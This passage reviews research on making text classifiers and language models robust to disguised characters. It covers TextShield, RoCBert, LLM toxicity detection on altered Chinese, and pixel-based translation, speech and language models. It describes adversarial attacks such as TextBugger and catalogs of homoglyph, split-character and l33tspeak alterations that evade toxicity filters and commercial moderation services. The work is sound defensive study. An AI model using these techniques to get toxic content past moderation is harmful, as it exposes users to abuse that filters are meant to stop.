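*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) is a three-step system designed to catch abusive and pornographic posts that users have disguised.

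First, a translation model rewrites the altered text x′ as ordinary Chinese. It picks the output

x* = argmax p(x | x′)

that is, the text it considers most probable given the altered one. The model is a recurrent network with attention, and it learned from 2 million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task. Half of the pairs came from film reviews and half from toxic-content data.

Second, the classifier computes three vectors for each character of the corrected text. One comes from the contexts in which the character appears, one from a small convolutional network applied to an image of the character, and one from the contexts of its pinyin. Third, the system combines the vectors, either by joining them at the input ("early fusion") or by running each through its own network and joining the results ("intermediate fusion").

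In one of the study's examples, a post insulting a novelist contains altered versions of "idiot" and "rubbish". The undefended classifier gave the post a 71.3% probability of being normal. The translation step repaired "idiot" but garbled "rubbish", and the classifier then gave the post a 74.2% probability of being toxic. Adding the joint embeddings raised this to 98.2%.

Li and colleagues collected 10,000 toxic and 10,000 normal posts for each of the two tasks, and a separate set of 2,000 real disguised posts per task. For the attack, they adapted TextBugger, an earlier English method that queries the classifier to find the most important words, tries several alterations of each, and keeps the most damaging one. They allowed up to four alterations per text, drawn from six kinds: inserting a character, spelling a word in pinyin, splitting characters, switching to traditional forms, and replacing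 characters with look-alikes or homophones. In the adaptive attack, TextBugger queried the whole defended system.

The table gives results for one of their two classifiers, a convolutional network, with intermediate fusion. The "disguised" columns cover real posts with more than three alterations. The last two columns give the share of adaptive attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| Defense | Clean, abuse, % | Clean, porn, % | Disguised, abuse, % | Disguised, porn, % | Attack success, abuse, % | Attack success, porn, % |
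|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 90 | 45.8 | 39.8 | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Baidu's spelling corrector | 85 | 90 | 45.7 | 55.5 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Joint embeddings | 87 | 89 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 59.5 |
| Translation | 87 | 89 | 83.6 | 87.0 | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Both | 88 | 89 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 21.9 | 23.6 |

The attack targeted only texts that the classifier had labeled correctly, so on abuse the full system would still be correct on about 69% of all texts under attack (0.88 × 0.781), and the undefended one on about 12%. Attacks on four commercial moderation services, from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Netease, succeeded between 81% and 94% of the time.

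Joint embeddings gained 27 points on disguised abuse without any adversarial training. The annotators had checked that the classifier's training posts contained no disguised words. The translation step, which is a form of adversarial training, gained 38 points by itself.

However, neither the table nor any other result in the study separates the effect of glyphs from that of pronunciation. Li and colleagues dropped pronunciation when they tested the system on English film reviews, where attack success fell from 88.0% to 26.5%, but every defended version there also included the translation step. Look-alikes may not have mattered much in the real posts, because the most common disguises were inserted characters and pinyin spellings, neither of which replaces a character with one of similar shape.

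The tests favour the defense in two ways. All of the disguised posts were toxic, so a classifier that treated every odd spelling as toxic would score 100%. The translation model was also trained on the same six kinds of alteration that the attack later used. Even so, in real posts it repaired over 60% of inserted characters but less than 30% of homophones.

The study also describes TextShield as needing no retraining, which is true of the translation step because it runs before the classifier. The glyph network, however, is trained together with the classifier, so adding it to an existing system requires retraining that system.

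### RoCBert

Su, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *RoCBert*, moved the altered examples into pretraining. RoCBert is a Chinese BERT whose input combines character, glyph and pronunciation features, much as in ChineseBERT. What is new is a contrastive objective, which trains the model to give a sentence and its altered version similar vectors. In its standard form, such an objective minimizes

−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(h, hⱼ)/τ) ]

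where h is the vector of the original sentence, h⁺ that of its altered version, and the hⱼ are the vectors of h⁺ and of unrelated sentences. The function sim measures similarity, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses. The fraction approaches 1 when h is close to h⁺ and far from everything else.

RoCBert addresses the mismatch that held back the picture-based ELMo of 2019. It learns which differences to ignore once, during pretraining, and each task can then start from the pretrained model. Su and colleagues tested it on five Chinese language tasks against three attacks that only query the model. It was more robust than the other pretrained models they tried, with no loss of performance on clean text. It also did best at detecting toxic posts that people had disguised by hand.

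The RoCBert paper reports that the model's semantic, phonetic and visual inputs all contribute to robustness. But RoCBert's lead over ordinary models comes from training on altered examples as well as from the extra features, so it doesn't measure how much glyphs add.

### Altered Chinese and current language models

Recent studies mostly test general-purpose language models. Yang and colleagues altered 2,533 toxic Chinese sentences in eight ways, three of them visual: swapping in a similar character, splitting characters, and using traditional forms. They changed about 28% of the characters in each sentence and discarded altered sentences that human judges found hard to read. Nine models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, then classified each sentence as toxic or not. Even the strongest missed some kinds of alteration, and the Chinese models had no clear advantage over the American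 ones.

Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on only ten altered examples raised its detection rate on two kinds of alteration from under 60% to over 98%, but it also raised false alarms on normal Chinese text from 2% to more than 30%. Native speakers who checked the answers concluded that the model still did not understand the altered text. It had apparently learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of toxicity, which a test on toxic posts alone would not reveal.

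*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which provides the most recent evidence, tested 12 models on 980 Chinese texts, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One type of alteration splits characters into components, such as 加 into 力口. The other builds the character from look-alike symbols in other scripts, such as カロ, two Japanese katakana letters. Models received the text as characters or, if they accept images, as a picture.

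Two annotators, shown the altered forms without context, identified the original character 99% of the time. The models did worse on altered text than on the originals:

- They missed harmful texts more often, by 6.1 percentage points.
- They flagged acceptable texts more often, by 4.7 points.
- Of the decisions that had been correct on the original text, 75.7% stayed correct.

Overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, much less than the last figure suggests, because some wrong answers became right. A model that started at 60%, for instance, would have lost about 15 points and gained about 10. Part of the change is therefore instability on borderline cases, which were common. Before the two annotators reconciled their labels, their agreement on the four categories was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

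Other features of the benchmark probably make the damage look smaller than it could be. Some of the "original" texts came from collections of disguised posts and already contained unusual spellings. The alterations came from a fixed catalog, not from an optimized attack.

Altering the words that decide the label, such as an insult or the name of a group, did more harm than altering the words around them. Substitutions from other scripts were especially hard for models that received characters, although people who had a preference chose them over split characters in 148 of 168 comparisons. The models may have seen katakana stand-ins much less often than split characters, which users write on purpose in ordinary Chinese posts.

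Wang and colleagues asked each model to report what it saw, the intended message, and its verdict. The models made errors at all three stages. Better glyph information could help a model read 力口 as 加, but some errors occurred after the models had recovered the message.

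## Translation and speech systems that read rendered text

In 2021, Salesky and colleagues built a translation model with no input vocabulary. It receives a picture of the whole sentence, so two strings that render identically get the same translation. Most of the Chinese glyph encoders, by contrast, drew one character at a time and combined the picture with an ordinary embedding.

Researchers have since used rendered text in a multilingual translator and in speech systems. These systems degrade far less than matching models with ordinary embedding tables when characters are replaced with look-alikes. The experiments hardly test whether they also beat an ordinary model that receives cleaned text.

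### Cutting a sentence into windows

The 2021 model translates a sentence in five steps:

1. A graphics library draws the text as a single line in shades of grey, using one of Google's Noto fonts. The image is as tall as the tallest characters in the font and as wide as the sentence requires.
2. A window w pixels wide moves along the image in steps of s pixels (the stride). At each stop, the program copies the slice under the window.
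3. A convolutional block processes each slice. It passes a 3 × 3 filter over the pixels, rescales the results and sets negative values to zero.
4. A linear layer turns the processed slice into a single vector.
5. An ordinary Transformer takes these vectors in place of token embeddings and writes the English translation from a vocabulary of 10,000 subwords.

The best setting for German was a 20-pixel window with a stride of 5, so each part of the sentence appears in about four successive slices. The overlap is useful because windows often cut through letters, and a letter cut in one slice is usually whole in the next.

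The filter, the linear layer and the Transformer are trained together on translated sentences, with no separate training in recognizing characters. One convolutional block is much smaller than an OCR system, which has to cope with different fonts, sizes and backgrounds, whereas here the software draws every sentence the same way. Salesky and colleagues also tried seven blocks, about the depth of a competitive OCR system, but training took five times as long and the translations did not improve.

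Salesky, in *Looking beyond Unicode for Open-Vocabulary Text Representations*, gives two reasons for rendering whole sentences. First, Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, and an Arabic vowel mark rendered separately from its letter ends up in the wrong place. Second, many languages have no spaces between words, and rendering the whole sentence avoids deciding where words begin and end.

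### Why the input needs no vocabulary

An embedding table has no vector for a token outside its vocabulary. The visual model instead computes its vectors with a function that accepts any slice x of the right size:

f(x) = P · ReLU(BN(K ∗ x)) + b

Here K is the 3 × 3 filter, BN is the rescaling step, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and P and b are the weights of the linear layer. The model can compute a vector for a slice of Georgian text even if it was trained only on German, but the Transformer will not have learned to use it.

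The function is also continuous. Once training ends, every step either multiplies and adds fixed numbers or cuts off negative values, so there is some constant L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

for any two slices x and x′. If a Cyrillic letter has exactly the same glyph as a Latin one, the right-hand side is zero and the vectors are identical. If an accent changes a few pixels, the vector can move only a limited distance. An embedding table has no such limit.

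This guarantee is weak, however, because L may be large and nothing in the training keeps it small. The Transformer can also amplify a small difference, which Boucher and colleagues later exploited to mislead this model with carefully chosen accents.

Replacing the embedding table with a function hardly changes the model's size. The best visual models usually had slightly fewer parameters than the text models, though the largest had 36.9 million, compared with 36.7 million for the text model.

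### Accuracy and cost on clean text

Salesky and colleagues trained separate models for seven source languages on transcripts of TED talks, with fewer than 200,000 sentences per language. For the main comparison, they tried many subword vocabulary sizes and kept the best one. In an appendix, they also tested a stronger text model with BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges during training so that the model sees each word split in many ways. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

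| Source language | Subwords | Subwords with BPE-dropout | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 | 32.3 | 31.6 |
| German | 33.6 | 36.7 | 35.1 |
| French | 36.7 | 38.1 | 36.2 |
| Japanese | 14.4 | 14.8 | 13.1 |
| Korean | 17.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 |
| Russian | 25.4 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Chinese | 18.3 | 18.3 | 17.6 |

The visual model beat the standard subword model only on German and lost to it by 0.4 to 1.3 points on the other six languages. It lost to BPE-dropout on all seven, by 0.7 to 1.9 points, so it was slightly less accurate.

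Even on German, most of the gain over subwords comes from using overlapping windows of text rather than from rendering them as images. Salesky and colleagues trained a version without images that splits the text into overlapping groups of three characters and looks each group up in a table. It scored 34.6 on German, which is about two thirds of the way from the subword model's score to the pixel model's. The same version scored only 1.4 on Japanese and 1.3 on Korean, where most three-character groups are too rare for the model to learn good vectors.

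With more training data, the results were mixed. On 4.9 million German sentences, the subword model scored 33.9 and the visual model 32.5, or 32.9 without the convolutional block. On 8.7 million Chinese sentences, the subword model scored 20.2 and the visual model 20.5, or 21.3 without the block. Both rankings reversed from the small-data results, which are therefore a poor guide to which approach will perform better with more data.

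The main drawback is slower training, because a sentence yields more windows than subwords. The next table lists average sequence lengths on the TED data and training times relative to the subword model.

| Input | German, length | Chinese, length | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 32.3 | 23.0 | 1.0× |
| Characters | 104.3 | 29.8 | 2.3× |
| Windows, stride 5 | 130.5 | 75.6 | 3.9× |
| Windows, stride 10 | 65.5 | 38.1 | 2.0× |
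| Windows, stride 15 | 43.8 | 25.5 | 1.4× |

A stride of 10 usually worked best, though training took twice as long as with subwords. The top German and Japanese scores came from a stride of 5, which took almost four times as long. German lost little from longer strides, with a best score of 34.8 at stride 10 and 33.9 at stride 15. In use, Salesky found no observable difference in speed between the visual and subword models, and drawing a sentence takes a fraction of a second.

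Training was also somewhat fragile. In the main search over window and stride settings, 13 of 140 runs ended with a BLEU score below 1, meaning the model had learned essentially nothing. For example, German scored 35.1 with a 20-pixel window but 0.5 with a 25-pixel window at the same stride. Larger training batches generally prevented such failures.

### Look-alikes, vowel marks and l33tspeak

Salesky and colleagues tested robustness by altering only the test sentences, so none of the models had trained on altered text. In the table, p = 1, which means that every word that can be altered is altered. The "corrected" columns show the scores on altered text that had been run through Google Docs' spellchecker.

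| Alteration | Subwords | Subwords, corrected | Rendered text | Rendered text, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin look-alikes, Russian | 1.6 | 2.1 | 22.0 | 20.4 |
| Vowel marks, Arabic | 1.7 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| L33tspeak, French | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| L33tspeak, German | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Letter swaps, French | 2.4 | 23.8 | 22.0 | 29.1 |
| Letter swaps, German | 1.9 | 1.9 | 25.9 | 14.1 |
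| Letter swaps, Russian | 5.4 | 10.8 | 18.8 | 18.2 |

The Russian test replaces Cyrillic letters with Latin look-alikes. The visual model kept 88% of its clean score, while the subword model kept 6%. A model that reads single characters did no better than the subword model, with a BLEU score of 0.2 when only half the words could be altered. In one example, the subword model translated a sentence that means "I'm going to tell you about that technology" as "I'm going to put my mouth in the dam of ecsta chhallogi". The visual model's only error was writing "this" instead of "that".

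The visual model still lost 3 points because some of the substitutes resemble the original letters without matching them exactly. In the example, a Latin R replaces Я, its mirror image, and a capital M replaces a small м. These visible changes make the test somewhat more informative than one with only identical glyphs, but most of the substitutes in the example look identical to the originals.

Salesky and colleagues tested small visible changes by adding vowel marks to Arabic text, which usually omits them. The marks change only 1% to 5% of the pixels but break up the subword model's familiar tokens. Salesky and colleagues write that the marks lower the visual model's score by at most 4 BLEU and the subword model's by up to 31. In their appendix, however, the visual model falls from 31.6 to 25.2 when every word is marked, a loss of 6.4. The gap between the models is still very large, and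 this is the study's best evidence that the visual model tolerates changes a reader can see.

L33tspeak was much harder. When up to 30% of words contained l33tspeak, the visual model scored more than 5 BLEU above the subword model, and Salesky reports a maximum gain of 7. At p = 1, both models failed completely. The shapes alone give little help, so the model has to rely on the surrounding words, which are also altered at p = 1.

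The subword model also treated digits in l33tspeak as numbers. For a French sentence about a man of "70 an5" (70 years) who wants "un3 nouvelle h4nche" (a new hip), its translation described a 75-year-old who wants "a third new hip", while the visual model's described a 70-year-old who would like a new hip.

### Swapped letters and real-world noise

The visual model was far more robust than the subword model to swaps of neighbouring letters, as in "langauge", a typing error unrelated to homoglyphs. With one swap in every word of two or more letters, the visual model scored 25.9 on German, while the subword model fell to 1.9. The swaps broke up the subword tokens, so the German input needed 2.25 times as many and most words became strings of single letters. The swaps also change the image slices, but the slices still contain most of the same shapes in nearly the same places.

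With swaps applied at p = 0.5, German scored 29.4 with rendered text, 13.1 with subwords and 10.8 with a version that used overlapping groups of characters without pictures. The protection against swaps therefore comes from computing the vectors from images, since the overlapping groups alone provide none.

BPE-dropout also made the text models more robust. Salesky reports gains of up to 9 BLEU on altered text. When 10% of words contained vowel marks or look-alikes, the text model with BPE-dropout still outscored the visual model because it scored higher on clean text. Above that rate, the text model kept getting worse while the visual model barely changed. BPE-dropout alone could therefore work well for someone who expects only occasional stray characters.

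On text with natural errors, the visual model's advantage was small or absent. Salesky and colleagues tested the TED models on Reddit comments in three languages and on Russian patent abstracts, again without further training:

| Test text | Subwords | Characters | Rendered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Reddit | 26.4 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Japanese, Reddit | 4.3 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| German, Reddit | 18.2 | 20.7 | 20.4 |
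| Russian, patents | 9.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 |

The largest gain over subwords, 2.2 points on German, is only slightly more than the visual model's 1.5-point lead on clean German. The patents are the most relevant case here because OCR errors had left Latin look-alikes in the Russian text. About 3% of the characters were outside the Cyrillic range, some legitimately, as in chemical formulas. The visual model scored 0.6 points higher than the subword model and 0.2 points higher than the character model.

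These tests are hard to interpret because models trained on talks do badly on patents whatever the input format. But they suggest that accidental look-alikes are too rare to justify a new architecture. The case for one depends on deliberate attacks, which can alter far more characters.

### Would cleaned text have been enough?

The study used a spellchecker to test how much cleaning the text helps an ordinary model. It worked very well in one case, French with swapped letters, where it raised the subword model's score from 2.4 to 23.8, slightly above the visual model's uncorrected score of 22.0. The same corrections raised the visual model's score to 29.1. On German with swapped letters, the spellchecker did not improve the subword model's score and lowered the visual model's from 25.9 to 14.1, evidently by replacing misspelled words with the wrong ones. It hardly helped the subword model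 with look-alike characters or vowel marks and made no difference on l33tspeak.

Salesky and colleagues conclude that normalization cannot fully solve the problem. They point out that a spellchecker works better for some languages and errors than others, and that different kinds of noise can occur together in more combinations than anyone can plan for. Both points are fair, but a spellchecker is a strange choice for undoing look-alikes, since it tries to guess the intended word when only the characters need converting.

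For the Russian test, a short table mapping Latin letters back to their Cyrillic lookalikes would undo most of the damage. The subword model would then probably score close to its clean 25.4, above the visual model's 22.0. For Arabic, preprocessing could delete the vowel marks. The study reports results for neither fix. Creanga and Dinu's later success with a lookup table on English text suggests such a baseline would have been hard to beat.

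The visual model is more likely to have an advantage on substitutions missing from the table of confusable characters, because it doesn't need such a list. It handled look-alikes, vowel marks and swapped letters without any change to the model. The 2021 study used known substitutions, so it didn't test this advantage directly. An experiment could do so by altering text with characters outside a published confusables list.

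### One translation model for many scripts

In *Multilingual Pixel Representations for Translation and Effective Cross-lingual Transfer* (2023), Salesky, Verma and colleagues extended the method to models that translate many languages into English. They wanted to avoid the limits of a subword vocabulary, which has to divide its entries among all the languages and covers some of them poorly. For example, the vocabulary of NLLB, a large multilingual translation model, lacks the common character 妈, which is repeated in 妈妈, the Chinese for "mother".

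The 2023 model uses 24 × 24 pixel windows at a stride of 12, with each window covering about three Latin letters. The small Transformer from 2021 was unstable when trained on several languages at once, so the 2023 study used more encoder layers and fewer decoder layers. With seven source languages, the visual model scored an average of 26.2 BLEU and the subword model 25.7. With 59 languages, the scores were 28.4 and 23.8.

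Most of the gain seems to come from languages that share a script. A training batch updates only about 3% of the rows in the subword table but every parameter of the image network. Belarusian had 4,509 training sentences, yet its score rose from 19.2 to 28.5, helped by more than 600,000 sentences in other languages written in Cyrillic. Bengali and Tamil, whose scripts had about 5,000 sentences each, did slightly worse than with subwords.

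The approach also made it easier to add languages later. After further training on Hebrew, whose script was not in its original training data, the seven-language visual model scored on average 30% higher than a subword model with a vocabulary extended for Hebrew.

These comparisons use unaltered text, so they add no direct evidence about attacks. They do show that visual input can improve accuracy on clean text when many languages share a model, which weakens the objection to the 2021 model that visual input always reduces it. The study covers only translation into English, the method is untested on long texts, and storing the rendered images takes much more disk space than storing text.

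Salesky and colleagues also note that robustness to look-alike characters can do harm. People replace letters to get past censors as well as spam filters and hate-speech detectors, and a model that reads the altered text correctly works as well for censorship as for filtering spam or hate speech.

### Pixel-TTS

A text-to-speech system has to pronounce every character it receives, so an unfamiliar one can spoil a word's pronunciation. Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel-TTS*, replaced the character table of such a system with pictures. Their system draws each character separately as a 16 × 16 grey patch, a format borrowed from PIXEL, a language model pretrained on images of text. It places the patches side by side in one strip.

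The strip must contain one patch for each short frame of audio, so the system fills the rest with white patches. At about 94 frames per second, a 75-letter sentence spoken in five seconds needs 75 patches for the letters and nearly 400 white ones. A single convolutional layer, whose filter is the same size as a patch, converts each patch into 512 numbers, in effect by multiplying its 256 pixel values by one learned matrix. The rest of the network turns random noise into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each pitch is over time, in a series of steps. A separate program then converts the spectrogram into sound.

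Arigala and colleagues compared it with Text-TTS, the same system with a table of 75 characters. They trained both on 585 hours of English audiobooks. To measure intelligibility, they transcribed the generated speech with a speech recognizer and computed the word error rate against the intended text.

On clean text, Pixel-TTS had a word error rate of 2.28% and Text-TTS 2.53%. Recordings of the real speakers scored 2.47%, so both systems are about as intelligible to the recognizer as people are. The gap between the systems is no larger than the variation in Pixel-TTS's own score late in training, which ranged from 2.16% to 2.57%. But Pixel-TTS also did better on two other English test sets and when imitating non-native speakers, so it probably has a small advantage.

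Sixteen listeners rated the sound quality of Pixel-TTS at 4.63 out of 5 and Text-TTS at 4.25, but Text-TTS scored slightly better on an automatic measure of naturalness. The listeners heard only ten samples from each system.

For the noise test, Arigala and colleagues replaced letters with Unicode look-alikes or l33tspeak digits at rates from p = 0.1 to p = 1. They describe the changes as character-level but do not otherwise define the unit of p. The table gives word error rates in percent.

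| Alteration | Text-TTS, p = 0.1 | Text-TTS, p = 1 | Pixel-TTS, p = 0.1 | Pixel-TTS, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes | 26.67 | 119.55 | 5.00 | 34.88 |
| L33tspeak | 15.35 | 101.15 | 9.87 | 77.18 |

Two of these rates exceed 100% because extra words count as errors. Even the lowest rate of look-alikes raised the error rate of Text-TTS to about ten times its level on clean text and roughly doubled that of Pixel-TTS. At p = 1, Pixel-TTS got about one word in three wrong, which suggests that many of the substitutes must have looked different from the original characters in the patches.

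Part of the gap arises because Text-TTS treats unfamiliar characters as the filler token that pads the text to the length of the audio, so an altered letter effectively disappears. L33tspeak digits disappear too, because the training text contains no numerals. Arigala and colleagues report no test of Text-TTS on normalized text. Converting the look-alikes back to Latin letters before synthesis should return the Text-TTS error rate to about 2.5%, half that of Pixel-TTS at the lowest noise level.

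The pictures are easier to justify for accented letters in new languages, because a program can't strip the accents without changing the pronunciation. After training on ten hours of German, Pixel-TTS had a word error rate of 9.85%, compared with 17.22% for Text-TTS, which was given new rows in its table for the German letters. A picture can show a model that ü resembles u but not how Germans pronounce it, and without any German training both systems were nearly unusable, with word error rates of 66.48% for Pixel-TTS and 71.49% for Text-TTS.

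In a multilingual version, the vectors of plain letters and their accented forms had an average cosine similarity of 0.989, compared with −0.002 in the text model. This may not show that the model recognizes related letters, because the comparison lacks a figure for unrelated ones. Letters such as a and k might also score high, since small dark shapes on a white background share most of their pixels.

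The 2021 translation model renders whole sentences, so it draws a combining mark on top of its letter. A system that draws each character separately would presumably give the mark its own patch, and the one-character and two-character forms of â would then produce different images. The reported tests do not cover this case.

### PIXEL-KWS

Keyword spotting is the detection of a chosen word or phrase in speech, such as a voice assistant's name. In an open-vocabulary system, the user types the phrase and the system must recognize it without a recorded example. *PIXEL-KWS* (Arigala, Gundluru and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using images of the typed phrase helps when it contains unusual characters, for instance because the user copied it from a web page.

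The system draws each character as a 16 × 16 image in a fixed-width font. Three small convolutional layers turn the image into a vector, and a recurrent network combines the characters into one vector for the phrase. A second network turns the audio into a vector of the same length. If the cosine similarity of the two vectors is high enough, the system reports a match. The researchers trained both networks with a contrastive objective, like RoCBert's, that pulls the vectors of matching phrases and recordings together.

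The baseline, Char-KWS, differs from PIXEL-KWS only in looking up each character's vector in a table, so comparing them isolates the effect of using images of the characters. The two systems performed almost equally well on unaltered phrases. Their equal error rates, measured at the threshold where a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equally often, were 9.57% for PIXEL-KWS and 9.55% for Char-KWS on the hard test set, and 0.41% and 0.43% on the easy one. Both models have about 11.4 million parameters.

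Arigala and colleagues then altered the typed phrases but not the audio. They replaced each eligible character with probability p, using either ten look-alike substitutions or eight l33tspeak ones. At p = 1, the look-alike substitutions changed 67% of all characters and the l33tspeak ones changed 42%. The table shows how many percentage points each set added to the equal error rate at p = 1. Random guessing would give a rate of 50%.

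| Alteration and test set | Char-KWS | PIXEL-KWS | Damage avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes, hard | +31.31 | +11.23 | 64% |
| Look-alikes, easy | +25.24 | +2.24 | 91% |
| L33tspeak, hard | +26.46 | +22.07 | 17% |
| L33tspeak, easy | +12.70 | +8.90 | 30% |

The last column is the share of the baseline's loss that PIXEL-KWS avoided. Look-alikes raised the baseline's error rate on the hard set to 40.85%, not far from guessing, while PIXEL-KWS reached 20.81%. PIXEL-KWS helped much less against l33tspeak, even though l33tspeak changed fewer characters. The difference was more extreme for the translation model, which by the same calculation avoided 87% of the loss from Russian look-alikes at p = 1 but only about 2% of the loss from French l33tspeak.

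PIXEL-KWS still loses 11 points on the hard set when look-alikes replace the original letters, although a person can barely tell them apart. The average cosine similarity between a letter's vector and that of its look-alike was 0.785, compared with −0.002 between different Latin letters. The encoder therefore does place look-alikes close together, but small differences in how the font draws them still produce different vectors. On the hard set, these differences are evidently large enough to affect the results.

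Image size made little difference on clean phrases. In the smallest version of the system, patches of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 24 × 24 pixels gave equal error rates (EERs) between 12.10% and 12.28%. A coarser image might blur the small differences between a letter and its look-alike, or make different letters harder to tell apart, but the comparison did not include altered text.

As with Pixel-TTS, the baseline had no vectors for the substitute characters and received no normalized text. Normalization would be especially easy here, because the attack uses only ten look-alikes and the user enters each phrase only once. The program could convert the characters at that point, or show the user a cleaned version to confirm.

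## PIXEL, a language model pretrained on images of text

The pixel-based translation and speech systems each learned one task from scratch. Systems that classify or tag text usually start from a pretrained model such as BERT, which has already learned much about English from unlabelled text and needs only a short round of extra training on labelled examples, called fine-tuning. PIXEL applies the same method to images of text. Rust, Lotz and colleagues (*Language Modelling with Pixels*, 2022) pretrained it on nearly the same English text as BERT, so comparing the two comes fairly close to measuring the effect of replacing tokens with images.

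### Learning from missing pixels

BERT's pretraining hides some tokens and trains the model to pick the missing ones from its vocabulary. PIXEL has no vocabulary, so it has to draw the missing part instead:

1. A renderer draws the text in a Noto font as a strip 16 pixels high and up to 8,464 pixels wide.
2. The program cuts the strip into as many as 529 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The patches lie side by side and do not overlap, unlike the sliding windows of the 2021 translation model. A black patch marks the end of the text.
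3. A linear layer turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds a fixed vector for the patch's position.
4. The program hides about 25% of the patches, in spans of one to six. The average span is 3.1 patches long.
5. The encoder, a Transformer with 12 layers, processes only the visible patches.
6. A smaller decoder with eight layers receives the encoder's output, with a placeholder vector in each gap, and predicts the hidden pixels.

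PIXEL's pretraining hides spans of adjacent patches. A patch fits only about two letters, so if single patches were hidden, the model could often finish a half-visible letter without knowing the word. Longer spans tend to hide whole words, so the model has to use the rest of the sentence.

Training minimizes the squared difference between the true and the predicted pixels,

L = (1/|Q|) Σ ‖n(xᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

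where the sum runs over Q, the hidden patches that contain text. Here xᵢ holds the true pixels of patch i and oᵢ the predicted ones, and n subtracts the patch's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation. The loss compares shapes, not meanings. If the hidden word is "cat", drawing "hat" costs less than drawing "dog". When several words would fit a gap, the model sometimes draws them on top of one another as a blur.

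For fine-tuning, Rust and colleagues replace the decoder with a small output layer for the task (the "task head") and train it together with the encoder, with no patches hidden. For tagging, the renderer starts each word on a new patch, and the head predicts the word's tag from that patch. PIXEL can't write text because its decoder produces pixels, not characters. Later models such as PIXAR and MIXAR were built to generate text.

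PIXEL's encoder has 86 million parameters and its decoder has 26 million, while BERT has 110 million. PIXEL was pretrained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.1 billion words compared with BERT's 3.3 billion. Training made roughly 16 passes over this text and took eight days on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs.

Running PIXEL takes about the same computing resources as running BERT. Rust and colleagues limited inputs to 529 patches so that a full input needs roughly as much memory as it does in BERT, and English text yields only slightly more patches for PIXEL than tokens for BERT. Their renderer drew about 3,900 lines of English per second. A fast BERT tokenizer processed 4,800 lines per second one at a time and 19,100 in a batch, but the renderer did not yet support batching.

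### Results on clean text

The table compares PIXEL and BERT after fine-tuning. Tagging is scored by accuracy. Dependency parsing identifies which word each word depends on and the type of relation, and its score is the share of words for which both are correct. GLUE is a set of nine English tasks, including sentiment analysis and inference. In the question-answering tests, the model marks the answer in a passage and is scored by F1.

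| Task | BERT | PIXEL |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging, English | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Parsing, English | 90.6 | 88.7 |
| GLUE average, English | 80.0 | 74.1 |
| Question answering, English | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| Tagging, Chinese | 58.6 | 92.8 |
| Tagging, Korean | 60.0 | 94.2 |
| Tagging, Coptic | 26.5 | 96.0 |
| Question answering, Korean | 14.9 | 78.0 |

PIXEL comes close to BERT on English grammar but falls further behind on tasks that depend on meaning. Its worst GLUE result is on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, where it scored 38.4 and BERT scored 60.3. On sentiment, the difference was only three points.

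PIXEL's large leads in the lower half of the table come mostly from gaps in BERT's vocabulary. BERT's English tokenizer turned 94% of the Coptic tokens and 85% of the Korean ones into the unknown-token marker, and PIXEL's lead in each language correlated closely with that share. A tokenizer made for the language removes most of the problem. Multilingual BERT, pretrained on 104 languages, scored 90.0 on the Korean questions, compared with PIXEL's 78.0.

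### Confusable characters and nine other attacks

Rust and colleagues tested robustness with Zéroe, the set of ten attacks that Eger and Benz had used against RoBERTa in 2020. They replaced its visual attack with one that substitutes characters using the Unicode Consortium's data on confusable characters. The examples below show what each attack could do to the word "penguins".

| Attack | Change | Example |
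|---|---|---|
| Confusable | look-alike characters | реnguins (Cyrillic р and е) |
| Inner shuffle | reorders all but the first and last letters | pegnuins |
| Full shuffle | reorders all letters | ngepnius |
| Disemvowel | removes vowels | pngns |
| Intrude | inserts symbols | pe'nguins |
| Keyboard typo | uses a neighbouring key | pwnguins |
| Natural noise | uses a common misspelling | pengiuns |
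| Truncate | cuts off the ending | penguin |
| Segmentation | deletes spaces | penguinsare |
| Phonetic | spells by sound | pengwins |

The confusable attack produced by far the largest difference on tagging. PIXEL's accuracy stayed above 92%, while BERT's fell to 38%.

Most of the other attacks hardly affected either model's tagging, so PIXEL had little to gain there. These were shuffled letters, missing vowels, inserted symbols, typos, misspellings, cut endings and phonetic spellings. Rust and colleagues did not run the segmentation attack on tagging, because a string of joined words has no single correct tag.

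Every kind of damage mattered more on language inference. Both models lost accuracy as the share of altered words grew, but PIXEL generally lost less. Its advantage varied by attack, and Rust and colleagues claim greater robustness only to most of the attacks. They give figures in the text only for confusables on tagging. They plot the other results from a single run of each model, so small differences between the curves may be due to chance. A smaller loss also doesn't imply a higher score, since PIXEL starts six points behind BERT on clean text in MNLI, a GLUE inference test.

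The study applied the attacks during both fine-tuning and testing, so both models had a form of adversarial training. That probably explains why most attacks did so little harm to tagging, and it makes BERT's collapse on confusables more striking. The likely cause of the collapse is the unknown-token marker. A misspelled word still breaks into known pieces, which BERT can learn to tag, but a word replaced by the marker loses its letters, and further training can't recover them.

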